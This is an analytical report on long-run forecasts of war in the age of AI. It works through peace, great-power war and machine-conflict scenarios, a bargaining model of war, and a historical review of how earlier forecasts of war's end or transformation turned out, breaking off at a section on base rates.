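# Long-run forecasts of war in the age of AI: peace, great-power war or permanent machine conflict

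## The three outcomes and how to state them so they can be checked

Long-run forecasts of war are predictions about whether people will fight several decades from now, how, and against whom. Many recent ones start from artificial intelligence (AI), robotics, quantum technology and biotechnology, but the forecasters disagree about where these technologies lead.

Some forecasters expect war between great powers to become unthinkable, others expect new technologies to cause such a war, and others expect machines to keep fighting each other at a low level indefinitely. A great power is a state able to fight any other state in a major war, which today means the United States, China and, on most lists, Russia. Any of these forecasters may also believe that soldiers will become obsolete, but that is a separate claim, because robots could replace infantry in a peaceful world or a violent one.

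The years since 1945 are the usual point of departure. The historian John Gaddis named them the Long Peace in 1985. Millions of people died in the wars of that period and great powers often took part, as the British strategist Lawrence Freedman recounts, yet they avoided direct war with one another. (American and Chinese troops did fight in Korea, so even this depends on who counted as a great power in 1950.)

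### The four technologies

AI is software that does work that otherwise takes human thought, such as spotting a tank in a video feed or finding flaws in an enemy's computer network. Some forecasts assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable people.

Robotics provides the machines, from cheap flying drones to uncrewed boats and ground vehicles. Human pilots steer many of them remotely, but an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone activates it.

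Quantum technology exploits the behaviour of single atoms and particles of light. Quantum sensors could let a missile navigate without satellites and might help a navy find submarines. A large quantum computer could break much of the encryption that protects today's messages.

Biotechnology changes living things or uses them as tools. Its military uses include developing vaccines faster, making soldiers stronger or more alert with drugs or implants, and engineering germs as weapons, which the Biological Weapons Convention forbids.

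Military planners work from similar lists. NATO is focusing on seven technologies, including AI, autonomy, quantum technology and biotechnology, according to the Danish association Atlantsammenslutningen. ODNI, the office that heads the US intelligence agencies, groups the likely changes of the next two decades by what they affect: how forces find the enemy and communicate, how much damage they do, who or what fights and makes decisions, and how supplies reach the front. Its analysts consider the inventions themselves easier to foresee. They find it hardest to predict how different armies will use them and which technologies will beat which others.

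The four technologies will probably not mature at the same time. Project Ploughshares (2025), a Canadian peace research institute, expected military AI to mature by 2030, but robotics and autonomy, human enhancement and quantum technology only around 2035 to 2040 or later. That date already looks too late for robotics, though it may still hold for machines that act alone. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, whose ventures develop drones for Ukraine, said in *AI & Drones*, an interview with Nathan Gardels, that Ukrainian drone units caused 96% of Russian casualties in March 2026. Human operators still steer many of these drones.

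### Who expects what

The case for peace began with nuclear weapons. After 1945 the major powers studied what another great war would look like and decided that they could not survive it. Freedman writes that great-power war perhaps "had almost abolished itself". Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani apply this argument to AI. In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, they say deterrence depends mainly on a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after an enemy's first attack. Their interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, sums up their view: while that ability lasts, even a state with a massive lead in AGI cannot fully impose its will. This is a claim about domination, and it supports peace only indirectly, since two states can deter each other from nuclear attack and still fight over an island.

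Schmidt has described another route to peace, through defence. In *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt's AI Expo serves up visions of war*, Goldman (2025) reported that the army Schmidt would build from scratch would have high-flying drones that watch everything and an AI network that sends bomber drones at whatever they spot. Schmidt said this would make it "essentially impossible to invade a country by land". But in the same speech he said AI could also start a war, because a country only six months behind in the AI race might conclude that it would never catch up, and would then have to consider bombing the leader's data centres.

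Alex Karp, chief executive of the data-mining company Palantir, thinks the United States will "very likely" have to fight a three-front war against China, Russia and Iran (Fortune, 2024). He thinks nuclear deterrence has become less effective because the West is very unlikely to use the bomb and its adversaries might. By April 2026, Karp and his co-author Nicholas Zamiska were arguing that the atomic age is ending and that the next era of deterrence will rest on AI (Fortune, 2026). That could be read as a forecast of peace or as a warning. Karp and Schmidt both have money in military technology, and their forecasts support buying more of it whether they are hopeful or alarming, which is a reason to ask them for dates and numbers.

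Researchers without a product to sell also see ways a great-power war could start. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes how a weaker state that is losing ground might automate its nuclear launch decisions, and how AI could help an adversary attack the computers commanders use to control their forces. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) look at smaller wars, which could draw in great powers on opposite sides or speed up an arms race by serving as testing grounds for AI weapons.

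The political scientist Erik Gartzke comes closest to predicting endless machine conflict, though he does not say that the fighting would never stop. In *Blood and robots* (2019), he argues that if machines reduce the harm each side suffers by fighting in place of people, conflict will become "more frequent, but less definitive". A battle between robot armies shows whose machines are better, but it settles less because neither side has suffered enough to show which cares more.

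*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sketches a scenario of prolonged machine conflict. Millions of drones guard the borders between hostile states and attack by themselves when anyone crosses a red line. Automated conflicts multiply, and the machines can keep fighting even as the people behind them die out. The scenario ends in a global war that kills almost everyone, so machine conflict can lead to great-power war as well as be an alternative to it.

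Zweibelson (2023) makes the boldest prediction about soldiers in *The Demise of Natural-Born Killers through Human-Machine Teamings Yet to Come*. He thinks this may be the last century in which humans matter on the battlefield. Schmidt made a milder prediction, telling Gardels that in future wars humans will "go in last, not first" and will keep the central role in decisions about life and death. These predictions are very different, although both could be summarized as "robots replace soldiers".

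### Forecasts that nothing could refute

Karp's prediction of a three-front war has no date, so it could be proved right but never wrong, even if no such war had happened by 2040 or 2060. It is also unclear whether troops would have to die on all three fronts, or whether air strikes on one and a naval blockade on another would be enough. "Very likely" could mean 65% or 95%.

Zweibelson's forecast is even less specific. He writes about "a century, perhaps less", considers the change unlikely in the next decade or two, and says it could come suddenly or "gradually, even invisibly". No observation could contradict an invisible change, so nobody will be able to score the forecast. He calls his article a thought piece, and it is fair to read it as one.

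Schmidt's claim about land invasion is hard to disprove for a different reason. He says invasion becomes impossible given a drone network that is "presumably designed to be un-jammable", so if an invader broke through, a defender of the claim could always answer that the network was not good enough. The claim would be much more useful if it said that a particular country, with a given number of drones, will not lose territory to a particular neighbour before a given year.

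More careful wording solves only part of the problem. Kempkey and colleagues use the probability yardstick of British intelligence analysts, which gives phrases such as "likely" or "highly likely" numerical ranges. That removes the ambiguity in Karp's "very likely". But they warn that their ratings express confidence in the direction of a change, not its size. They judge that more small wars are likely to raise the chance of a great-power war, but the rating would be the same whether the chance rose from 10% to 11% or from 10% to 40%. That judgement also applies only if capable AI spreads to smaller states and armed groups, and they do not forecast when that will happen.

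### Four statements to judge in 2075

A forecast becomes checkable once it has a date, actors and a threshold. With the end of 2075 as the date, the claims come out like this:

| Claim | Statement to judge on 31 December 2075 | What would settle it earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Peace between great powers | Since the end of 2026 no great powers have fought each other openly with at least 1,000 battle deaths | A war that passes 1,000 deaths proves it false |
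| Great-power war | At least one such war has happened | The same war proves it true |
| Permanent machine conflict | The same parties have fought a machine conflict for at least 20 years | A conflict that reaches its twentieth year proves it true; if none is under way early in 2056, it is false |
| Obsolete soldiers | No great power has more than a tenth of the combat troops it had at the end of 2026 | Nothing, since an army can always recruit again |

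The first two rows, peace and great-power war, are opposites, so their probabilities have to add up to 100%. Machine conflict can accompany either one, so a forecaster who divides 100% among all three has made an arithmetic mistake. The mistake is a natural one because people usually present the three as rival futures.

"Unthinkable" is also a stronger word than the first row requires, because forty-nine years without a great-power war could be luck. Someone who means unthinkable should be willing to put the chance of war at 1% or 2% for the whole period, and a critic should argue with that number.

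A state counts as a great power if it fits the definition on the day the fighting starts. India might well fit it by 2060. Proxy wars, in which outside powers support opposing sides without fighting each other openly, do not count, nor do cyberattacks or a border clash that kills forty people.

Machine conflict means fighting below the level of open war, done mostly by uncrewed weapons that find or attack targets with little human input. The war in Ukraine does not qualify, despite its drones, because it is an open war and people still make many of the decisions to attack. The parties may be states or armed groups. A forecast that requires great powers on both sides is narrower and should have lower odds.

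Nobody can observe permanence, so the third row needs a cut-off. This report's own choice is twenty years of conflict between the same parties. That is long enough for the leaders who began the conflict to have left office and for most of the original weapons to have worn out. A cut-off of ten or thirty years would give different odds.

The threshold of 1,000 battle deaths can be a problem when machines do most of the fighting. Two great powers could wreck thousands of each other's drones and crewless ships while hardly anyone dies. Under these definitions that is a machine conflict rather than a great-power war, whatever it costs. One could set a threshold in dollars instead, but historical records measure war by deaths, so the forecast could not be compared directly with them.

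In the last row, "combat troops" includes the people who steer weapons from a distance. Schmidt told Gardels that the drone operator is now the highest-value target on the Ukrainian battlefield, so it is hard to argue that such a person is no longer a soldier. The limit of one tenth is again a choice. It seems about right for "obsolete" because it leaves room for ceremonial guards and a few specialists, much as armies still keep some horses.

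### War's nature and its character

If AI changes what war is, past wars may be a poor guide to future ones, which would cast doubt on all four statements.

The discussion goes back to Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general whose *On War* appeared in 1832. He understood war as organised violence for political aims, and he saw three things at work in it: violence and the passions behind it, chance, and politics. He also stressed friction, the build-up of small mishaps that makes simple things difficult in the field. Most officers learn from him a distinction between war's nature, which stays the same, and its character, which changes with tools and methods. *Understanding War’s Enduring Nature Alongside its Changing Character* (Mewett, 2014) gives the standard version of this distinction. On this view, the machine gun and the drone changed how people fight without changing the nature of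 war.

An essay from the Association of the United States Army (AUSA) disputes that reading. It argues that the slogan about war's unchanging nature rests on a misunderstanding of Clausewitz's comparison of war to a chameleon. Officers take the comparison to mean that war changes its appearance but not its nature. But Clausewitz wrote that war is more than a true chameleon, which suggests that its nature can change too.

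AI has raised doubts even among people who taught the standard version. In February 2018, reporters asked Jim Mattis, a retired Marine general who was then US defense secretary, about AI on a flight home from Europe. *Artificial intelligence poses questions for nature of war* (2018) recounts that he explained that war's nature is human and therefore does not change, then admitted that AI made him doubt his own theory. If war's nature is fixed because humans wage it, that reason no longer applies when something that is not human makes the decisions.

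A 2023 essay in Big Think argues that human strategy grew from brains that evolved to find food and mates, form coalitions and avoid lions. An AI in command would have none of those drives and its only goal would be to win, so the psychology at the centre of war would disappear. An essay in Military Strategy Magazine sets a stricter condition, arguing that AI could change war's nature if it became both superintelligent and conscious, but that even then war would remain organised violence for political aims.

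Others deny the change altogether. Another essay in Military Strategy Magazine holds that AI exposes war's human core, which people cannot delegate, by taking over the practical details. *Will War's Nature Change in the Seventh Military Revolution?* concludes that war will remain violent, politically directed and full of friction, even with intelligent machines at every level.

Much of this dispute depends on who sets the aim. A government that lets software choose targets, or even plan a campaign, still decides what it wants and when to stop. War then still serves political ends, as Clausewitz described, though with some of the fear and exhaustion removed. Somebody also has to define victory, and states often fight for less than all they could get, which the Big Think essay overlooks when it assumes that the machine's only goal would be victory. War's nature would change fully only if machines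 pursued political aims of their own, and an autonomous weapon that picks its own targets is far from doing that.

The base rate of war, meaning how often it has happened in the past, comes entirely from wars that humans started, endured and got tired of. The more of those steps machines take over, the less forecasters can rely on it. That is a reason to put wider error bars on any forecast for 2075, but it does not by itself make war more or less likely.

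### The bargaining model

Gartzke raises the definitional question of whether a war without human casualties is still a war, but sets it aside to ask how fighting with fewer losses would change people's reasons for going to war. His answer draws on Fearon's (1995) model in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, which is built around a puzzle. Wars destroy lives and wealth, and most end in some settlement, so both sides would gain by agreeing on that settlement beforehand. An explanation of war has to show what stops them from doing so.

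Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 100, say a province. If they fight, the first state wins the whole prize with chance *p*. The war costs the first state *a* and its rival *b*, in the same units as the prize.

- On average the first state gets 100p − *a* from fighting, so it accepts any peaceful share above that.
- The rival gets 100(1 − p) − *b* from fighting. It will therefore concede any share up to 100p + *b*.

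The settlements between these two limits form the bargaining range, the peaceful deals that both sides prefer to fighting. Its width is always *a* + *b*, the combined cost of the war. As long as war costs something and the two sides agree about *p*, such a deal exists.

If p = 0.6 and the costs of war are 15 and 10, the first state expects 60 minus 15, or 45, from war and accepts anything above that. The rival expects 30, so it will concede up to 70. A settlement at 58 leaves both better off than war, with 58 for the first state and 42 for the rival. If replacing soldiers with machines cuts the costs to 3 and 2, the range of settlements both prefer to war shrinks from 45–70 to 57–62. A deal is still possible, but diplomats have much less room to negotiate one.

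Then let the first state become too confident. It believes that p is 0.7, while its rival still believes 0.6.

| Costs of war | First state's belief about p | Least it accepts | Most the rival concedes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 and 10 | 0.6 | 45 | 70 | Deal possible |
| 3 and 2 | 0.6 | 57 | 62 | Deal possible |
| 15 and 10 | 0.7 | 55 | 70 | Deal possible |
| 3 and 2 | 0.7 | 67 | 62 | No deal |

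The same error prevents a deal only when the costs of war are low. In general, a deal is still possible if the disagreement about the odds, in percentage points, is smaller than the combined costs. Here the disagreement is 10 points, and the combined costs are 25 in one case and 5 in the other. In an extreme example from Fearon, the prize is $100 and war costs each side $20. If both sides feel sure of victory, each demands at least $80, so no split can satisfy both.

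The forecasts of peace and of machine conflict correspond to very high and very low costs of war. Suppose a nuclear war would cost each side 200, twice the value of the prize. The two sides can disagree about their chances of winning by at most 100 percentage points, which is worth 100, so overconfidence could not outweigh their combined costs of 400. This is the argument for peace through deterrence, and it depends on both sides expecting retaliation. Gartzke's forecast of frequent, indecisive robot fighting applies when costs are close to zero and small misjudgements are enough to cause fighting.

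Fearon measures the costs of war relative to what the sides stand to gain. If two states see little worth winning from each other, the costs in the model are large even when neither expects much damage. Cheap drones therefore narrow the bargaining range only where the stakes stay high.

Fearon names three things that can keep rational leaders from reaching a deal. One is private information combined with a reason to lie about it. Leaders know more than their rivals about their own forces and resolve, and they can gain better terms by bluffing, so a rival cannot simply take their word. Before the war of 1904, many Russians looked down on the Japanese army. Fearon cites the historian Ian Nish, who suspected that a deliberate Japanese policy of secrecy contributed to this.

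AI may make this kind of error more common. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that nobody can count AI the way inspectors count planes or missiles, and that rival governments will probably disagree about how far it has shifted power between them. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's model to a war between AI systems and people, and observes that there is no obvious way to turn a test score into a chance of victory. The same problem applies to states armed with AI. On Fearon's strict definition, two analysts who have the same facts and still disagree are not fully rational, so he would classify some of these errors differently, but their effect on the bargaining range is the same.

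The next cause is a commitment problem. Even if both sides know the odds exactly, they may fail to agree on a settlement because one side cannot be trusted to keep it later, for instance once it has grown stronger. This problem underlies preventive war, in which a state attacks to stop a rival from becoming stronger, and Schmidt's scenario of bombed data centres.

The last is an indivisible stake, such as a throne that only one prince can occupy. Fearon found this explanation less convincing. States can usually offer money or link the dispute to another issue, and he notes that Mafia families have used lotteries to share out building contracts. Powell (2006) later argued that indivisible stakes are commitment problems rather than a separate explanation. A lottery for the throne would work if the loser could be relied on to accept the result.

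The model also treats each state as a single actor. Fearon sets aside leaders who enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm, although he believes such cases are very important in practice. Suppose, in the example, that the first state's leader feels only 3 of the 15 the country would lose by fighting, and expects to gain popularity worth 15. That leader will refuse anything below 60 − 3 + 15 = 72, and the rival will concede no more than 70, so they go to war even though both sides know the true odds and a deal would be better for both countries. Goldstein also leaves out leaders' motives and domestic interest groups, on the grounds that nobody can say much about them so far ahead.

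Fearon's model also assumes that states choose war. In the scenario from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, a drone fleet attacks because somebody crossed a line, without any leader weighing a share of the prize against the losses from fighting. The model could still fit if the choice was made when the government wrote the rule, accepting the risk of an unwanted war to make its threat more credible. But this works only if the people who wrote the rule understood that risk.

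## How earlier forecasts of the end or transformation of war turned out

Nobody can check a forecast for 2075 yet, but people have been predicting since the 1890s that war would end or that machines would take it over. In *The Future of War: A History* (2017), Freedman reviewed such predictions and found most of them wrong. The forecasters still got a good deal right, and some never made the claim they are now remembered for.

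### War as suicide and war as bad business

Jan Bloch, a Warsaw banker, published six volumes on the future of war in 1898. A year later the British journalist W. T. Stead published an English abridgment with a long interview and a stronger title, *Is War Now Impossible?* Stead wrote that great wars had become physically impossible. Bloch also used the word "impossible", but explained that any attempt at such a war "would result in suicide". He meant only war between great powers, and dismissed colonial campaigns and the recent Spanish-American War as irrelevant.

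Bloch's argument started from the rifle. A soldier could now fire several shots without reloading, smokeless powder no longer gave away his position, and the bullet flew so flat that it could hit anyone standing along a mile of its path. Bloch cited a calculation that 100 men in a trench could put 336 of 400 attackers crossing 300 yards out of action. He therefore expected both armies to dig in. After terrible early slaughter, neither would be able to reach the other. He summed up the future of war as "not fighting, but famine", because the war would drag on until the countries ran out of food and money.

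The great powers went to war in 1914 anyway, and much of it looked as he had described. The western front became a line of trenches, and hunger wore down Germany and Austria-Hungary. Revolution broke out in Russia, which Bloch had also predicted, as Sapper (2008), in *Overcoming War*, recounts. (He was wrong about smaller things, such as a coming rifle with a 3 mm bore.)

But he had expected armies to give up attacking "for ever" after the first massacres, and instead generals kept ordering attacks for four years. Governments borrowed, printed money and rationed food, and lasted far longer than he had thought they could. By 1918 armies had also learned to break into trench lines with tanks, better artillery and new infantry tactics.

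*The Future of Warfare in 2030*, a study by Cohen, Chandler and colleagues (2020) for the research organisation RAND, cites the historian Michael Howard's finding that European officers around 1900 knew frontal attacks against modern firepower would kill very many soldiers. The officers concluded from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 that a country with enough endurance could bear such losses and win. Bloch had estimated the losses fairly well, but he had not shown that governments would refuse to accept them.

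In *The Great Illusion*, the English writer Norman Angell (1910) argued that conquest could no longer make a country richer, because modern wealth rests on credit and contracts. A conqueror who confiscated property would destroy the confidence behind that wealth and cause a collapse that spread to the conqueror's own economy, while one who left property with its owners would gain nothing. Angell wrote that no individual German got a single mark's worth of Alsatian property when Germany annexed Alsace. He also pointed out that Belgium's 3% government bonds sold at 96 and Germany's at 82, so investors evidently did not need a country to have a large army before they would trust it.

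Many people took Norman Angell to be saying that war could not happen. When the First Balkan War broke out in 1912, Winston Churchill mocked those who called the danger of war an illusion, and a magazine announced "The Débâcle of Norman Angell". Angell replied in *Peace Theories and the Balkan War* (1912) that the illusion was the benefits of war, not its likelihood, and that whether war came depended on how wise or foolish the parties were. In his preface of October 1913, he repeated that war was futile, not impossible. According to the World Peace Foundation's *The Great Illusion 114 Years On*, people still widely misstate his argument.

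So the outbreak of war in 1914 did not refute Angell. His economic argument has a mixed record. The victors of 1918 collected only a fraction of the reparations they demanded from Germany, as he would have expected. But Nazi Germany later extracted enormous payments from occupied France, which shows that a ruthless enough conqueror can profit, at least for a few years.

In terms of the bargaining model, Angell argued that the prize was worth much less than people thought. That helps keep the peace only if leaders believe it and are seeking wealth. In 1914 Austria-Hungary's leaders wanted to crush Serbia, and Germany's leaders feared that Russia would soon be too strong to fight. The German fear was a commitment problem, which an argument about the economics of war would not have removed.

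### Machines in place of men, and bombers over the trenches

Stead told Bloch that Rudyard Kipling expected war to end once somebody invented a machine certain to kill half the combatants in every battle. Nikola Tesla, the electrical inventor, had once believed something similar, but by 1900 he thought he had been wrong, because people respond to every new weapon by inventing a better one.

Nikola Tesla wanted to take soldiers out of battle. He had demonstrated a radio-controlled boat in New York in 1898, and in "The Problem of Increasing Human Energy", an article for *Century Magazine* in June 1900, he described where the technology might lead. Operators would steer the first fighting machines from a distance, and later machines would act as if they had minds of their own. Fewer and fewer people would take part, until machines fought machines while the nations watched. Once battles no longer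 caused bloodshed, he thought, lasting peace would follow.

Tesla was right about the machines, though about a century early. But operators in Ukraine aim many of their drones at people, and according to Schmidt those drones account for nearly all Russian casualties. Tesla did not explain why a country whose machines had lost would accept the result while it still had people to fight, or why the winning machines would stop after destroying the others. Gartzke starts from the same problem when he argues that robot battles settle little.

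Between the world wars, many strategists hoped or feared that aircraft would win wars quickly by flying over the trenches. Liddell Hart (1925), in *Paris or, the future of war*, argued that a modern country's weak point was the will of its civilians, which bombers could attack without first defeating the army. The British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament in 1932 that "the bomber will always get through". In 1937 British planners expected sixty days of German bombing to kill about 600,000 people.

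The Blitz of 1940–41 killed roughly 43,000 people in eight months, but British civilians did not force their government to make peace. Allied bombing killed several hundred thousand German civilians, yet German arms production peaked in 1944, and the country fought on until armies overran it. The forecasters had underrated radar, which guided fighters to the bombers, and misjudged how people would behave under bombardment. Japan is the best case for their view, since it surrendered before anyone invaded its home islands. But by then it had suffered a naval blockade, a Soviet attack and two atomic bombs as well as conventional bombing, and historians still argue about which of these mattered most.

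### Nuclear deterrence and the 1990s revolution

The atomic bomb made part of the bombing theory plausible again, because a few aircraft getting through could now ruin a country. In *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), the American strategist Bernard Brodie wrote that the chief purpose of armed forces had been to win wars, but from now on it "must be to avert them".

Brodie argued that the bomb could prevent great wars, but that the United States first had to make sure it could still retaliate after a surprise attack, which would take planning and money. The popular version, that the bomb made great wars impossible, leaves out this condition. Brodie also expected other countries to have the bomb within five to ten years, and the Soviet Union tested one after three.

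No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other openly. Brodie went too far when he wrote that armed forces would have almost no useful purpose besides averting war, since American soldiers were fighting in Korea four years later. His forecast still has the best record of these. Judging how much of that was luck depends partly on the statistics of past wars, but the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 could have proved him wrong.

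The next big forecast came out of the 1991 Gulf War, in which American-led forces defeated Iraq in six weeks, including about 100 hours of ground fighting. Many American strategists concluded that sensors, computer networks and precision weapons amounted to a "revolution in military affairs". *The Military-Technical Revolution* (1992), Andrew Krepinevich's early assessment for the Pentagon, argued that new technology brings a revolution only when armies also change how they organise and fight. A less careful popular version held that wars would become short and cheap for whoever owned the technology.

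General William Westmoreland, who had commanded American forces in Vietnam, said much the same around 1970. He predicted that armies would find, track and target enemy forces almost instantly, as Heather Roff recalls in *Book Review Roundtable*, a set of reviews of Freedman's book introduced by Schake. Saigon fell to a less advanced army in 1975.

Most of the forecast technology did arrive. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about land warfare in 2020. Ten senior US Army scientists rated how fully each technology existed anywhere in the world, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (entirely). The average rating was 0.76. Forecasts about information, such as sensors and command systems, averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. The lowest-rated group, at 0.50, was weapons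 that hit targets in direct view, including lasers and electromagnetic guns.

These scores somewhat overstate the forecasters' accuracy. Kott and Perconti left out predictions too vague to judge, and accepted a tested prototype as fulfilling a prediction even if no army used it. They also did not count failures to foresee a technology, which they acknowledge are just as serious. Dates are also harder to predict than inventions. An earlier study by Fye and colleagues, which counted forecasts as successful only if the timing was roughly right, found that only 14% of technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead succeeded.

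None of the 81 forecasts was about who would win a war or how long it would last. American forces took Baghdad within three weeks in 2003, then fought insurgents there for years. In Afghanistan, the Taliban returned to power in 2021 after a twenty-year war against far better-equipped American forces.

### Freedman and his reviewers

Freedman thinks the common mistake is to expect a knockout blow, a first strike or single great battle that settles the war. Planners forget that a resilient enemy may fight on until economic and political strength matter more than the opening move. He gives three reasons why predictions go wrong: forecasters are often campaigning for something, bureaucracies discourage people from considering unwelcome possibilities, and organisations assume that the future will resemble the recent past. Some people make the opposite mistake and announce that everything is about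 to change.

Michael Brown and Pavneet Singh, who worked with the Pentagon's technology outreach office, object in Schake's roundtable that Freedman looks almost entirely at Britain and the United States and neglects economic strength. They also think he underrates technology, and they expect the side with significantly superior technology to win a future war. They explain Korea and Vietnam by saying that American leaders were unwilling to use everything they had. This explanation concedes most of Freedman's argument, because a forecast also has to predict whether leaders will be willing to use a weapon. Their point about economics is better, and it applies to both world wars.

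Roff objects that Freedman hardly mentions the Korean and Vietnam wars, although they shaped American military technology and planning for decades. This is a serious gap for anyone forecasting AI's effects, because in both wars a nuclear superpower with better equipment failed to get the result it wanted. Mike Gallagher, a congressman at the time, complains that Freedman's book shows how often forecasts fail but offers little practical help in making better ones.

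A history of famous mistakes can also make forecasting look worse than it is. Cohen and colleagues note that in 1921 American planners named Japan as the most probable enemy and developed ideas that the navy used twenty years later. Some warnings also turn out wrong because people act on them. American preparation for a huge war in Europe during the Cold War looks misguided given that the United States fought in Vietnam instead, but it may be one reason the European war never happened.

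### Official forecasts with dates

Government forecasters are usually more cautious than Bloch or Tesla, and sometimes so cautious that their forecasts can't be proved wrong. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *The Character of Future War to 2030* (2024), for example, quotes British defence officials who wrote that change in some technological fields was "likely to be particularly dramatic".

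Many official predictions that are specific enough to check turn out to be correct. Cohen and colleagues cite a count of 66 predictions in ten American defence reviews since the Cold War, of which 40 were correct and eight partly correct. But the reviews missed events that helped decide where soldiers were sent: the attacks of 11 September 2001, the insurgency in Iraq, the rise of Islamic State and Russia's first attack on Ukraine.

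RAND finished the research for its series on the future of warfare in 2018 and published it in 2020. The series looked ahead to 2030 and a little beyond, and its volume on armed forces was *Military Trends and the Future of Warfare* (Morgan and Cohen, 2020). The National Intelligence Council's *The Future of the Battlefield* was a background paper for *Global Trends 2040*, the long-range forecast that American intelligence analysts published in March 2021. Several of the claims in these works can already be judged.

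| Claim | Source | Due | State of play in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Middle East is the likeliest place for the United States to fight openly, mostly against terrorists or to stabilise weak states | Cohen and colleagues | 2030 | Right about the region so far, but in June 2025 American aircraft bombed a state, Iran |
| China's economy could become the largest by 2030, possibly by 2027 | Cohen and colleagues | 2030 | Failing: in 2025 it was less than two-thirds the size of America's in current dollars |
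| China and Russia will probably prefer methods that stop short of open war | Morgan and Cohen | 2030–2035 | Wrong about Russia since 2022, right about China so far |
| Weapons that choose their own targets could be in use | National Intelligence Council | 2040 | Possibly true already: UN experts described such drones in Libya in 2020, but it is unclear whether they attacked by themselves |
| States will probably compete more by covert means, including attacks on undersea cables and jamming of satellite navigation | National Intelligence Council | 2040 | Largely true: jamming is common around the Baltic, and ships have damaged several cables there, though intent is hard to prove |
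| Submarines could become easier to find | National Intelligence Council | 2040 | Open |
| Wars involving large or medium powers could be very violent from the start and still drag on | National Intelligence Council | 2040 | True of Ukraine, where the full-scale war entered its fifth year in February 2026 |

Cohen and colleagues suggested that large-scale war might be less likely in Europe than in Asia or the Middle East, partly because of nuclear deterrence and partly because Russia was a declining power. Less than two years after they published, Russia began the largest European war since 1945. They were asking where American troops would fight, though, and American troops have not fought Russia. But they could have drawn the opposite conclusion from Russia's decline, since a declining state has a motive for preventive war.

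The intelligence analysts did better, but they made safer claims. Most were about what "could" or "may" happen by 2040, and a forecaster deserves only partial credit when such a claim comes true. The analysts were also sensibly doubtful about new weapons. They described hypersonic missiles, which can manoeuvre and fly at more than five times the speed of sound, as very hard to stop, but added that this had yet to be shown. In May 2023 Ukraine reported using an American Patriot system to shoot down a Kinzhal, which Russia calls a hypersonic missile.

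Project Ploughshares predicted too slow a pace of technological progress. In *The future of global conflict*, Cantafio Apitz and Marijan (2023) combined 20 reports by Western governments, institutes and companies, and recorded when each expected a technology to have passed its final tests. From these dates, they estimated that military AI would reach that stage in 2030, and robotics, human enhancement and quantum technology in 2035 or later, because they expected regulation, ethical objections and technical limits to slow progress in those three fields.

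The date looks reasonable or slightly late for AI, since Israel and the United States were already using AI to suggest targets by 2024. It was wrong almost at once for robotics, because Ukraine built more than a million drones in 2024 alone. The obstacles on the Ploughshares list are strong in peacetime, but a country fighting for survival can drop much of its regulation, and Ukrainian workshops got round the shortage of specialised equipment by buying cheap civilian parts. Cantafio Apitz and Marijan noted that some existing drones could reportedly find and attack preset targets by themselves, but they treated the arrival of autonomous armed systems as unsettled, and they may still turn out to be right about full autonomy.

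In 2015 Robert Work, then the US deputy defense secretary, said it would be shameful if the first one through a breach ten years later was not a robot. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade reported an attack near Kharkiv using only ground robots and drones. The idea was therefore possible within his ten years, although such attacks were not yet routine and US forces did not carry out this one.

Most of the 20 reports placed military uses of quantum technology no earlier than 2040. Nothing so far contradicts that date or the one for human enhancement, but both are harder to trust because the same method was wrong about robotics.

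### Four recurring errors

Many forecasters correctly predict a weapon but misjudge how governments will respond to it. Bloch foresaw the trenches and Tesla foresaw the drone, and both assumed that governments would then stop fighting. To get from what a machine can do to what a government will do, a good forecaster identifies who will make the decision and what else they want. An author who describes the drones in detail and then simply announces that invasion will end hasn't explained why governments would give it up.

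People expected short, decisive wars before any of these technologies existed. In 1914 the German chancellor expected a "brief storm", and in 2022 Russian columns drove towards Kyiv as if the war would last a few days. Some wars are short, as in France in 1940 and Iraq in 1991, but it is a mistake to count on one. Readers can check a forecast for this mistake by seeing whether it covers a second year of war. A forecast that makes the mistake describes the first week in detail, with missile ranges and lists of targets, but omits recruits, ammunition factories and why the losing side would give up.

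Forecasts can also fail because enemies respond. Radar spoiled the plans of the bomber enthusiasts, and insurgents in Iraq answered American precision weapons with roadside bombs and by hiding among civilians. In Ukraine, jamming cut the radio links to drones, so both sides began to fly some of them on long fibre-optic cables. One test of a forecast is whether it would survive the simplest response available to an opponent, and Schmidt's "presumably" un-jammable network fails it. Longer forecasts are more vulnerable, because fifty years leaves time for many rounds of response. Sometimes, though, nobody finds a good response. After eighty years there is still no reliable defence against a large nuclear attack, which is much of the reason Brodie's forecast has lasted.

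The last error is to treat "irrational" as if it meant "will not happen". Bloch came close to this error, and Angell's readers made it when they interpreted him. A forecast that calls war impossible or unthinkable can be tested by replacing that word with "very damaging" and checking whether the conclusion still follows. It follows only if the leaders who decide know how much damage war would do, would suffer it themselves, and do not fear that waiting would be worse. At least the last condition was missing in 1914, when Europe's leaders feared that waiting would be worse. Nuclear weapons make the first two conditions much easier to meet, since a leader can hardly overlook the prospect of retaliation or count on escaping it.

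## The starting odds: what the record of past wars shows

It is safer to start a forecast with the base rate of great-power war and then raise or lower it for whatever has changed. A forecaster who starts with a story about drone swarms and data centres can make almost any outcome sound likely. An insurer likewise asks how many similar houses burn down each year before looking at the wiring. Starting from a number also makes disagreements easier to find. If two people start at 40% and end up at 10% and 60%, each has to explain why they changed their estimate.

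Great-power wars are rare, though, so adding or dropping one or two changes the answer a lot.

### Which wars, and since when

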